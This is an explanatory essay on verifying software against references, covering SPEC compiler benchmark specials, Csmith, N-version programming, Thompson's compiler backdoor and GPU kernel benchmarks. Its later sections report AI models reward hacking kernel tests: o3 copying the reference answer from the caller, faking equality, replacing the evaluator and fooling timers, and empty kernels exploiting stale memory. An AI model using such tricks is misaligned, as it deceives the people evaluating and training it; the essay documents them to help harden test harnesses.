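1. SPEC supplies the source code of the benchmarks, which the tester may not modify except in a few narrow circumstances.
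2. The tester supplies the computer and the compiler and chooses the compiler's optimisation settings. These settings must not contain the names of a benchmark's files, variables or subroutines.
3. SPEC's own tools build and run each benchmark and compare its output with an expected set, usually within a tolerance that the benchmark defines. SPEC calls a mismatch a "miscompare".
4. The tools run each benchmark three times and take the median time, or run it twice and take the slower time. They compare this with the time on a reference machine, and the geometric mean of the resulting ratios is the overall score.

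The reference check does less here than in the Ada suite. It stops a compiler from gaining speed by skipping calculations that affect the answer, and a run that passes is then scored only on time. In the notation of the fixed-set argument, protecting y still determines which executables are acceptable, but y has no bearing on which of them is fastest. A buyer wants to know how quickly the machine will run other programs, but a compiler designed around the benchmark and its data can produce an executable that gives every correct answer and is fast only on that benchmark.

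### The ruling on xalancbmk

One of the integer benchmarks, 523.xalancbmk_r, converts documents from XML, a text format for structured data, into formats such as HTML. It belongs to the SPECrate suite, which runs many copies of a program at once and measures throughput. The companion SPECspeed suite, which times a single copy, includes nearly the same program under the name 623.xalancbmk_s.

In early 2024, SPEC attached a note to published results that depended on certain versions of Intel's C and C++ compiler. SPEC ruled that the compiler had improved the performance of two benchmarks by "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to perform a transformation with narrow applicability. SPEC said it would publish no more results that used the optimisation, but it left the existing ones in its database for historical reference. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600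 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that SPEC marked more than 2,600 results and that the affected compiler versions were 2022.0 to 2023.0.

SPEC objected to how the compiler had achieved the speed, because a customer's own programs would probably not benefit. The marked results had passed the output check, and the processors really did finish the work that fast. Nothing in the ruling suggests that anyone had altered the reference outputs.

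The best available figures for the gain come from the news site Phoronix, as reported in TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*. According to these figures, the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9% for SPECspeed and by around 4% for SPECrate. This implies a much larger effect on the single benchmark. Each integer suite contains ten benchmarks, so if one runs f times as fast and the others stay the same, the geometric mean rises by a factor of f^(1/10). A gain of 9% requires f = 1.09^10, or about 2.4, and a gain of 4% requires about 1.5. Averaging over ten benchmarks limited the distortion of the overall score and also made it harder to notice.

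ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares published results from an HPE server that used an affected compiler and a Dell server that used a newer version, 2023.2.3, without the optimisation. The Dell server had slightly faster processors of nearly the same design. It scored higher on nine of the ten integer benchmarks but clearly lower on xalancbmk, the one SPEC had named. Because the machines differ, the comparison cannot isolate the optimisation, but this pattern is hard to explain in another way. The comparison also shows that Intel had removed the optimisation before SPEC's notes appeared.

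The companies that published the marked results were often server makers such as HPE, Dell and xFusion, while Intel had written the compiler. SPEC assumes in its rules that testers are honest, and states that no independent auditor checks the results. An honest server maker could follow every instruction and still submit an unrepresentative score, because the prior knowledge was built into Intel's compiler. The ban on benchmark names in the settings would not prevent this, since a compiler can apply a built-in transformation without receiving the benchmark's name.

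Intel told TechRadar that it respected the committee's decision and was focused on performance in real workloads. It neither admitted nor disputed that the compiler had relied on knowledge of the benchmark.

The benchmark xalancbmk stands in for a large class of programs that SPEC cannot test one by one. A general improvement to the compiler speeds up the benchmark because it speeds up the class. If a transformation relies on the benchmark's particular code and data, the score is no longer evidence about the other programs, however realistic the benchmark is. This answers a fair objection from a commenter on Tom's Hardware, who argued that a compiler that speeds up a realistic benchmark is doing something useful, and that nobody should care about the score on an unrealistic one. People who use the same program on similar data might still have gained something. SPEC published its verdict without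 describing the transformation, so outsiders cannot judge how narrow it was.

### General applicability as a rule

SPEC based its ruling on a rule about which optimisations are allowed. Under the 2017 rules, anyone who publishes a result is claiming that the optimisations used produce correct code and improve performance for a class of programs larger than the SPEC suites. The vendor must recommend the optimisations for such a class, and they must be generally available, documented and supported. If a result appears to break the rules, SPEC can demand a new run or require the tester to make the optimisation more general.

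Comparing outputs cannot enforce this rule, because the outputs are correct either way. Somebody has to find out what the compiler did and judge whether it would help other programs. SPEC admits that it is sometimes hard to distinguish a legitimate optimisation that happens to suit its benchmarks from one that targets them. It relies on peer review before it publishes a result on its website, and the reviewers have a motive to look closely because the CPU committee includes Intel and several of its competitors, among them AMD and Arm (SPEC, 2026). Even so, more than 2,600 results had appeared before the notes did.

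The new edition, SPEC CPU 2026, released on 5 May 2026 with 52 benchmarks, has a more explicit rule. It bans "benchmark specials", methods so narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark that they do not reasonably apply to independently written real-world code. SPEC first applies two objective tests. Under the first, a method counts as a special if it recognises a benchmark by its name or another signature, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark's source, input or output files, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark before compilation. The wording of the xalancbmk ruling closely matches this last condition. The second test clears a method if it speeds up at least one independent piece of real-world code by more than 1.75%, comparing the median of ten runs with the method on to the median of ten with it off.

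If a method meets both tests or neither, the committee weighs softer evidence, such as whether its preconditions are too specific to occur in a real program. The rule used to rely on vendors' claims about their own products. It now relies more on an experiment that competitors can repeat, using code that SPEC must be able to review. The threshold for clearing a method is still low, because one piece of one program is enough and a large vendor can search a great many programs. That is presumably why a method that meets both tests still goes to the committee.

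The rule also allows testers to run the public benchmarks as often as they like to find the compiler settings that give the best score, a practice known as flag mining. These settings are ordinary compiler options that a customer could use too, but a combination chosen as the best of hundreds of trials on these benchmarks will probably perform better on them than on other programs.

SPEC could reduce both problems by keeping the benchmarks' input data secret, but under its rules, later testers should be able to obtain the suites and reproduce a published result, which requires the data. Instead, it replaces the tests from time to time. According to SPEC, benchmarks that carry over from 2017 have new workloads, newer source code or both. A transformation fitted to the old data may therefore no longer work, though vendors can study the new code and data as freely as they could the old. ServeTheHome's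 list of the new benchmarks, in *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite*, does not include xalancbmk. SPEC explains omissions only in general terms, saying that it could not update some programs and that others added little information about performance. It will stop accepting results from the 2017 edition for its website in early November 2026, six months after the May announcement.

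## Compilers compared with other compilers and with rebuilt copies of themselves

SPEC replaces its public benchmarks every few years, but a tester who only needs to check that a compiler translates programs correctly can generate new random tests every few seconds. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so the tester has no stored answers. In differential testing, the tester gives the same program to several compilers and investigates any disagreement. Each compiler serves as a reference for the others, which works as long as they do not make the same mistakes.

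### Random programs without a known answer

The best-known generator of this kind is Csmith, which writes programs in C. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe how they used it:

1. Csmith writes a program that ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its global variables.
2. A script compiles the program with several compilers and runs the results. It sets a time limit, because about 10% of the programs apparently never finish.
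3. The script compares the checksums. If two differ, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, the tester suspects the minority.
4. The researchers cut the program down to a few lines that a compiler developer can check by hand.

When only two compilers are compared and their outputs differ, there is no majority to show which one is wrong, so the tester has to choose in advance which to trust. Developers did this when they used GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, as the reference for a compiler written by AI agents.

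Writing the test programs is the hard part, because the C standard does not give every program a single meaning. It has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, after which a program may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several results. For example, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined. Compilers of the time treated x + 1 > x as true for every x, yet computed the largest integer plus 1 as the most negative integer. The standard allows both, so if the test programs contained such operations, the compilers would keep disagreeing without any of them being wrong.

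Csmith builds each program piece by piece and discards any piece that could make the program's result ambiguous. To check this, it tracks where each pointer may point and which variables each expression reads or writes. When it cannot rule out ambiguity in advance, it adds runtime checks, such as small functions that replace ordinary arithmetic and prevent overflow. The C standard leaves some choices to each compiler, such as the size of an integer, so testers compare only compilers that make the same choices.

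Vendors could study the fixed public Ada and SPEC suites beforehand, but they cannot special-case a program that does not exist until the test begins. Fresh inputs also allow an estimate of how often a compiler fails, which IBM's advance knowledge of the Ada suite ruled out. If a compiler translates a million Csmith programs correctly, testers can be 95% confident that it mistranslates fewer than about three in a million programs from that generator.

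However, Csmith tests compilers only on the kinds of program it generates. In 2011, it did not produce floating-point numbers, strings, unions or recursion, so its tests could not reveal bugs in those features. Its programs are also recognisable, because they all end with the same kind of checksum and use the same arithmetic functions throughout. A dishonest vendor could make its compiler detect such programs and switch off the riskier optimisations for them. Yang and colleagues do not report any vendor doing this, but random inputs only prevent a compiler from special-casing individual tests. It could still special-case all of Csmith's programs.

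### What Csmith found, and the verified compiler

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of eleven compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM, the other main open-source compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. A version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux, for instance, compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 into code that evaluated 1 as larger.

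Some of the bugs that Csmith found with random programs also affect real programmers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release, and on at least eight occasions application developers independently reported a bug that Csmith had already found. Yang and colleagues estimated the cost at less than $1,000 per bug, including salaries.

The Csmith team also ran a million random programs through successive versions of GCC and LLVM. The share that LLVM mistranslated fell from 7.5% in version 2.4 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. LLVM's developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found, so part of this improvement may be specific to programs like Csmith's. In another experiment, adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's own test suite raised its line coverage, the share of the compiler's lines that the tests execute, by only 0.45 percentage points. Csmith apparently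 found bugs mainly by running already tested parts of the compiler in new combinations, so coverage can be a misleading measure of a test suite.

CompCert's developers had proved, with a computer checking each step, that its optimisations preserve the meaning of the program. Csmith still found six bugs that produced wrong code, all in the front end, the part that reads the C source, which the proof did not cover. Two other bugs arose because the proof relied on a formal description of the PowerPC processor that omitted the limit on numbers in a 16-bit instruction field. CompCert produced an instruction with a number too large for the field, and the assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected it.

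CompCert's developers responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. As of early 2011, their development version was the only compiler in which Csmith found no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. Csmith found no bugs in the middle stages of CompCert, which optimise the code, whereas most of the bugs it found in GCC were in those stages.

Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers print the same wrong checksum. They admit that they would have missed an error shared by every compiler in a test, because the outputs would have agreed. But shared errors usually affect only some of the compilers, so the fact that they saw no such case is good evidence that shared errors were rare. This result is surprising because a famous experiment had found the opposite.

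### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming is a method for building reliable software in which several teams write the same program independently and a voter takes the majority output. In the 1980s, some of its advocates also proposed testing two versions against each other on many inputs and treating any answer they agreed on as correct. Both uses depend on separately written programs rarely failing on the same input.

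In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. For each input, the program had to produce 241 yes-or-no results, most of them for intermediate steps such as whether certain points fit inside a circle. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier project. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the 28th program's.

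The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If program i fails with probability p_i, independently of the others, then the chance that two or more fail on the same input is

1 − Π(1 − p_i) − Σ p_i Π(1 − p_j),

where the second product runs over all programs other than i. The first product is the chance that no program fails, and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. With the failure rates that Knight and Leveson measured, the formula predicts about 127 such inputs in a million. They observed 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

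The students had made similar mistakes without communicating. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a program compares numbers with limited precision. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everybody. They do not blame the specification, which an earlier project had helped to debug.

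A coincident failure misleads a comparison only if both programs give the same wrong answer. When the results are yes or no, two programs that get the same condition wrong will almost always do so. A checksum has many possible values, so two unrelated compiler bugs will hardly ever produce the same one. Csmith also excludes programs whose meaning is open to interpretation. These differences probably explain part of the contrast between the studies. Another reason, according to Yang and colleagues, is that most compiler bugs occur while a compiler is working on its internal representation of the program, and different compilers use very different representations.

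### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote the objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written about five years after the first publication. The critics said the programs were a casual class assignment, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages, where only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

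Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not measure coincident failures. In their own study, programs had failed on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated and sometimes lay in different parts of the code. The UCLA group had published no failure rates for its six programs, so nobody could tell whether they failed independently. UCLA's specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed many of the algorithms, which gave its programmers less freedom to write diverse programs.

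One of the critics, Mark Joseph, made the better point that a voter produces a wrong result only if the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson had counted any two failures on the same input, whether or not the wrong results matched. But when they repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results, the outcome was the same.

The dispute was over method, so the most useful evidence is a NASA study that used a development process close to UCLA's. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of another program, and the researchers again rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics, co-wrote the report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). According to Knight and Leveson, an average version failed on 0.6% of inputs and an average group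 of three on 0.02%. Voting thus cut the failure rate by a factor of about 30, even though the failures were correlated.

Knight and Leveson argued only that nobody should calculate the benefit of voting by assuming independence, not that voting was useless. Measuring that benefit directly is not a workable alternative for aircraft controls and similar systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can establish independence at the failure rates such systems require.

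### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five AI coding tools: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. The tools ran 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen 3.6 Plus, and wrote in Pascal, Python or Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

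| Failures on a million inputs | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Failures of an average program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of an average group of three, by majority vote | about 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

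The 1986 figures for groups of three follow from Knight and Leveson's published counts, and the estimates in the last row follow from the failure rates in both studies. Voting reduced the average number of failures almost twentyfold for the students' programs but only threefold for the agents'. The agents' programs look closer to independent than the students' in the second and third rows, but those rows give the same weight to an input that makes two programs fail as to one that makes fifteen fail.

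The agents' failures came mostly from a single mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The reported averages are consistent with a group of about 18 programs that all failed on the same 419 inputs. Programs written in different languages also shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. A tester who used one program of such a pair as the reference for the other would probably have seen no disagreement.

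Ron and colleagues still recommend the method, because 68% of the groups of three had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) also reports a modest gain, from a study of twelve language models on 224 programming-contest problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30% of that possible gain.

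### Thompson's compiler

A reference produced by the suspect program itself can share a fault with that program by design, not just by accident as programs by different authors can. This can happen with compilers because many are written in the language they translate. Building a new copy of a C compiler from its C source requires a working C compiler, usually the previous copy of the same one.

Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), shows what can go wrong, beginning with a harmless example. In C, \v stands for a vertical tab, which has the code number 11. The first time somebody adds this rule to the compiler's source, they must write the number 11, because the existing compiler does not recognise \v. Once they have built and installed the new compiler, they can replace the 11 in the source with \v. From then on, the number is only in the compiler's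 binary, and every later copy gets it from the binary that compiled it.

Thompson used the same mechanism to hide a trap:

1. He added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and changed it during translation, so that it accepted a second password known to him.
2. He added more code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into it. For this he needed a self-reproducing program, one that can output its own text.
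3. He compiled the altered source with the normal compiler and installed the result.
4. He restored the original source.

Anyone who now read the source of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong. Rebuilding the compiler from this clean source would not remove the trap, because the installed binary would compile it and insert the trap into the new copy.

Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, obtained Thompson's 99 lines of C and 20-line script in 2023 and ran them on a simulated Unix system from the 1970s. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) reports that the clean compiler occupied 10,724 bytes and the altered one 12,918. When the altered compiler compiled the clean source, the result was also 12,918 bytes. This first copy differed in a few bytes from the compiler that produced it because each contained the name of its source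 file. After one more round of compilation, the copies matched exactly.

A suspicious user might therefore use the installed compiler to rebuild the compiler from clean source, then compare the two binaries. They would match, just as they would for an uncompromised compiler. Write-protecting the rebuilt copy would not help, because this reference was already wrong when the suspect compiler produced it.

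Thompson deployed his compiler backdoor once, on colleagues at Bell Labs. According to Cox, who pieced the story together from several accounts, the group noticed that its compiler grew slightly each time it compiled itself. A bug in an early version of the backdoor added a byte to every copy. Comparing successive copies could reveal the early version, but not the corrected one.

### Building the same source by two routes

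The defence is to bring in a second compiler that does not descend from the first. The method is known as diverse double-compiling, and Cox calls David Wheeler's doctoral thesis the definitive reference on it (Wheeler, 2009, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*). Let A be the installed binary under suspicion, S its published source, and T the second compiler. The tester then proceeds as follows:

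1. Compile S with A, and call the result A1. This is the suspect's self-built copy.
2. Compile S with T, and call the result T1. T1 should do the same job as A, but its bits will be very different, because T has its own way of turning source into machine instructions.
3. Compile S with T1, and call the result T2.
4. Compare A1 with T2, bit by bit.

If A is an untampered build of S, then A and T1 are two executables of the same source. One may be slower, but given the same input they must produce the same output. Steps 1 and 3 give both of them S as input, so A1 and T2 must be identical. If A contains Thompson's trap, it inserts the trap into A1. A was not used to build T1, so neither T1 nor T2 contains the trap, and A1 and T2 differ. With the compiler that Cox ran, A1 would have been 12,918 bytes and T2 10,724 bytes.

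The second compilation in step 3 is essential because T1 and A1 differ even if neither has been tampered with, so comparing them directly would not reveal tampering. T2 and A1 should be bit-for-bit identical, since the same compiler design generated both.

Among other conditions, the method requires a deterministic build, in which the same source and compiler always give the same bits. Many builds are not deterministic, because compilers record the time, the current directory or the user's name in the binary. The file name in Cox's first comparison had the same effect. Programmers call a build reproducible when they have removed all such influences. Otherwise, even a compiler that has not been tampered with will fail the comparison, and the tester will have to find out whether the difference is harmless.

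S must also be the exact source of A, down to the version and build settings, or a legitimate change will look like an attack. S should not depend on behaviour that the language leaves open, because A and T1 might then act differently even without a trap. These problems, too, cause false alarms rather than a false pass.

A false pass is possible if T contains the same trap as A, though T can have other faults. An unrelated bug in T may break the build or cause a mismatch, but it is very unlikely to reproduce Thompson's trap bit for bit. Cox adds that T only has to compile S once, so it can be small and extremely slow, which makes it easier to inspect. Independence is easier to defend here than in Knight and Leveson's experiment, since nobody writes a self-reproducing trap by accident. However, an attacker who can reach both compilers can plant the same trap in each. Thompson warned that the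 assembler, the loader or the processor's microcode could also hold such a trap, so a tester who runs both builds on the same machine still relies on everything the builds share.

As with any rebuilt binary, a match does not show that the source is good. A trap written openly in S passes the comparison, so somebody still has to read S.

The developers of Go avoid the problem in another way, by never requiring a version of their compiler to build itself. They build each version with an earlier release, in a chain that goes back to Go 1.4, which was written in C. Anybody can repeat the chain from there and compare the final binary with the published one. Cox reports that the Go team used this approach to verify a version of the Go tools distributed with Ubuntu, without using Ubuntu. The chain still starts with a C compiler, but users can choose which one and repeat the process with another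 if they distrust the first.

### Proving that an optimisation preserves meaning

Every method so far compares outputs or binaries from two sources, but translation validation needs no second compiler. After the compiler optimises a piece of code, a separate tool tries to prove that the new version does the same thing as the old one for every possible input. In 2011, Yang and colleagues mentioned the related idea of proving two compilers' outputs equivalent, but thought such tools were unlikely to handle large programs soon.

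One tool of this kind is Alive2, which Nuno Lopes, John Regehr and colleagues introduced in 2021 for LLVM. It takes a function in LLVM's internal representation before and after an optimisation, translates both versions into logical formulas, and uses an automatic solver to search for an input on which the new version does something the old one does not allow. If the solver finds one, the optimisation is wrong and the tool can show the input. If the solver proves none exists, the optimisation is correct for that function.

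In one of the LLVM bugs that Csmith found, the compiler simplified the condition "x = 0 or x < −3", where x is a signed integer, to "x < −3". The two conditions differ only at x = 0, where the first is true and the second is false. If x has 32 bits, a test that picks x uniformly at random has about one chance in 4.3 billion of hitting that value, but a solver can derive it from the two conditions. The solver needs no reference output, because the unoptimised code defines what the optimised code may do.

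The two versions do not always have to agree. Replacing x + 1 > x with "true" is correct in C even though the addition may overflow, because overflow is undefined and the old version allowed any result in that case. The tool therefore needs an exact definition of what each instruction permits. If the definition is wrong, the proof applies to the wrong language, just as CompCert's proof applied to a processor without the 16-bit limit.

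Alive2 also examines loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, so it can miss errors that appear only after more. It checks one function at a time and cannot validate optimisations that depend on several functions together. The solver may run out of time or memory on large functions and give no answer. Because Alive2 compares two stages inside the compiler, it does not cover the front end that reads the source or the final step that produces machine code. Thompson's compiler changed the text of the login program before any optimisation took place, so both versions would have contained the second password and the proof would have succeeded.

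## GPU kernels compared with a reference in the same process

Alive2 tries to prove that two versions of a function agree on every input. Testers of code for graphics processors (GPUs) usually just run the new code on a few random inputs and compare its results with those of a trusted program. Requiring exact equality would reject many good GPU routines anyway, because of rounding differences.

A GPU kernel is a routine that runs on a GPU. Making one fast can take a specialist weeks, so AI developers are trying to get language models to write kernels, and they train the models by rewarding code that is correct and fast. Correctness and speed are hard to measure reliably because the model usually submits a Python file that the test harness loads into its own process, where the submitted code can access the reference answer, the comparator and the clock.

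### How KernelBench tests a kernel

The most widely used test of this kind comes from Stanford University. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* presents 250 tasks: 100 single operations such as matrix multiplication, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 complete neural networks. For each task, the model receives a working program written in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI, and has to replace its operations with custom kernels. The harness then proceeds as follows:

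1. It fills the input arrays with random numbers. Each task has fixed array shapes, such as 1 × 128 in one simple addition example.
2. It runs the PyTorch reference and the submitted kernel on the same input.
3. It compares the two outputs element by element. If the kernel gives x and the reference gives y, they match when |x − y| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |y|.
4. It does this for five random inputs, and the kernel has to match on all of them.
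5. It times both programs and divides the reference's time by the kernel's, so a kernel that takes half as long has a speedup of 2.

The lab chose five inputs to keep the evaluation quick. It fixed the shapes to get specialised kernels that need little compute, since a kernel built for one shape can be much faster than a general one. The loose tolerance lets a kernel use less precise numbers or a different algorithm.

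The test was hard for the models of the time. *KernelBench* (2025) reports that in February 2025 fewer than 15% of generated kernels were faster than PyTorch. The reasoning models o1 and R1 got just under 55% of their kernels wrong, and other models got more than 70% wrong.

Some large speedups were real, so a tester can't reject a kernel just because its speedup looks too good. One task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by a full matrix. The PyTorch program builds the whole diagonal matrix and multiplies it out. Several models wrote code that only scales each row of the full matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which was more than 12 times as fast. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, report a speedup of 64 times from the same idea, using a model they had trained from DeepSeek-V3.

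### Taking the reference answer from the caller

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which describes OpenAI's model o3 cheating on METR's tests. In one test, o3 had to write a fast kernel for prefix sums, the running totals of a list. The scoring program computed the reference answer before it called o3's function. In Python, a function can inspect the chain of calls that led to it, including its callers' variables. The function o3 wrote searched this chain for the reference answer and returned it. It also disabled the command that makes the scoring program wait for the GPU to finish, so the measured time was close to zero.

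Write protection would have changed nothing here, because o3's code only read the answer.

The code also contained a real kernel, which it ran whenever it found no reference answer to copy. Anyone who tried the function outside the scoring program would have seen it work at an ordinary speed.

### Results left over in GPU memory

A kernel can also return the right answer by accident. PyTorch keeps released blocks of GPU memory and reuses them without erasing them, because erasing takes time. A harness may run the reference, copy the result elsewhere and release the block. When the submitted kernel then requests a block of the same size for its output, it may get the one that still holds the reference result. If the kernel writes nothing, the harness compares the reference result with a copy of itself.

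The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, lists empty kernels that pass this way among the common forms of reward hacking. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, found the fault in the original harness while training their own model. They point out that a kernel that correctly computes only part of its output would also pass, because the rest of the block is already right. As with GenProg's deleted target files, this can happen unintentionally, since a kernel that leaves out the last few rows by mistake gets the same false pass.

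A fault of this type invalidated the best-known speed claims of 2025. Sakana AI had built a system in which language models translate PyTorch code into kernels and then improve them over many rounds. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a median speedup of 1.34 times across the 250 KernelBench tasks, with peaks of 381 times for a normalisation step and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which are zero above the diagonal.

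Simple arithmetic should have raised doubts about the second peak. Even if both matrices are triangular, skipping the zeros reduces the work by at most a factor of about six. The remaining factor of about 25 would have had to come from outperforming a library routine that specialists have tuned for years.

Within days of the announcement in February 2025, outside programmers reran some of the published kernels and could not reproduce the gains. One found that a kernel was about three times slower than PyTorch. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. It apologised and promised to revise the paper.

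The search method made the fault worse. When a system keeps the fastest kernel that passes, a kernel that does no work will outrank any real one, so a single false pass is enough to displace all the legitimate results for a task.

### Outputs that always compare equal

In another of METR's examples, o3 attacked the comparator. Its function returned an object derived from PyTorch's array type, with the right shape, number format and device, so it passed the preliminary checks. The object's equality operation always returned true, the same trick that can fool pytest. It needed memory for only one number and took almost no time. Hiding the reference answer would not have stopped this, since the function never used it.

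On a different METR task, involving programming-contest problems, o3 skipped the comparison by replacing the evaluation function with one that always reported success.

A tester can remove the altered equality operation by converting the output to plain numbers before comparing it. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, achieves a similar effect by accepting a result only if the output is a genuine array with the expected structure.

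### Leaving the work to the library

The simplest way to match a PyTorch reference is to call PyTorch, which gives a speedup of about 1. Comparing outputs cannot detect this, as with the sorting function that calls its own reference.

Harnesses therefore began checking submissions for a custom kernel, and models learned to include one that does nothing useful. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes several variants that appeared during reinforcement learning. Some submissions defined a kernel but never called it, and some called it but ignored its result. Others computed the answer in PyTorch and then passed it through a kernel that only copied it, which also defeats a harness that checks whether a custom kernel ran.

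A better measure is the share of GPU time used by the custom code. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* applied it in July 2026 to models that had to write kernels in the FlyDSL language. It counted the operations that each model got fully right, and the operations in which FlyDSL code used more than half of the GPU time. The counts were 23 and 10 for Kimi-K2.6, 23 and 11 for Qwen3.7-Max, and 18 and 6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The second count includes operations that the model didn't get fully right, so it can be higher than the first, as it was for Claude Opus 4.7 (24 and 26).

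Whether a library call is cheating depends on the purpose. An engineer who only wants a fast, correct operation loses nothing if the model picks a good existing routine. But the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can write the routine itself, and a library call doesn't show that.

### Misleading the timer

A GPU runs separately from the main program, which puts work into a queue, called a stream in Nvidia's CUDA, and continues without waiting. To time a kernel, the harness has to wait until the GPU has finished. If it waits for only one stream and the kernel has put its work into another, the timer stops while the GPU is still calculating.

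Li and colleagues saw this during training, when their model began to create additional streams. KernelBench's timer reported an 18-fold speedup, although the computation took as long as before. The outputs are correct if the harness compares them after the work on those streams is complete.

*SOL-ExecBench* (March 2026) reported that its benchmark's checks had rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, 14.5% of the total. Of these, 134 replaced a timing function so that it returned a lower number, 100 hid work on another stream, and 67 saved the correct results during the correctness check and replayed them during the timed runs. A harness can prevent replays by using new inputs for the timed runs and checking those outputs as well.

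Lower precision was the most common reason for rejection, with 259 cases. The agent calculated with 16-bit numbers where the task asked for 32-bit ones, then converted the result back. KernelBench deliberately allows this, and its tolerance is loose enough for many such kernels to pass. The same kernel can therefore count as a good optimisation under one benchmark's rules and an exploit under another's, so a rate of reward hacking means little unless the reader knows which rules were applied.

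### How often o3 cheated

METR found that an early version of o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software problems. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems that includes kernel writing, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run.

METR offers three possible explanations for the gap but did not test them separately. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea of bypassing it. The tasks may also be harder, and the software through which the model runs commands was different.

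METR also looked for cheating differently on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, it looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. Most HCAST scores can't be suspiciously high, so METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet flag suspicious runs and reviewed those by hand. When METR tried both methods on one set of runs, the model found four of the five known cases and checking for high scores found three. HCAST cheating is therefore probably undercounted, but an undercount of that size would explain very little of a 43-fold gap.

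METR added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. It planned to do so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR also asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the prefix-sum task followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" each time.

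### What reinforcement learning did with and without checks

Training by reinforcement turns an occasional trick into a habit. Baronio and colleagues scored each kernel as

S = 0.3 + (reference time ÷ kernel time) if it was correct, and 0 otherwise.

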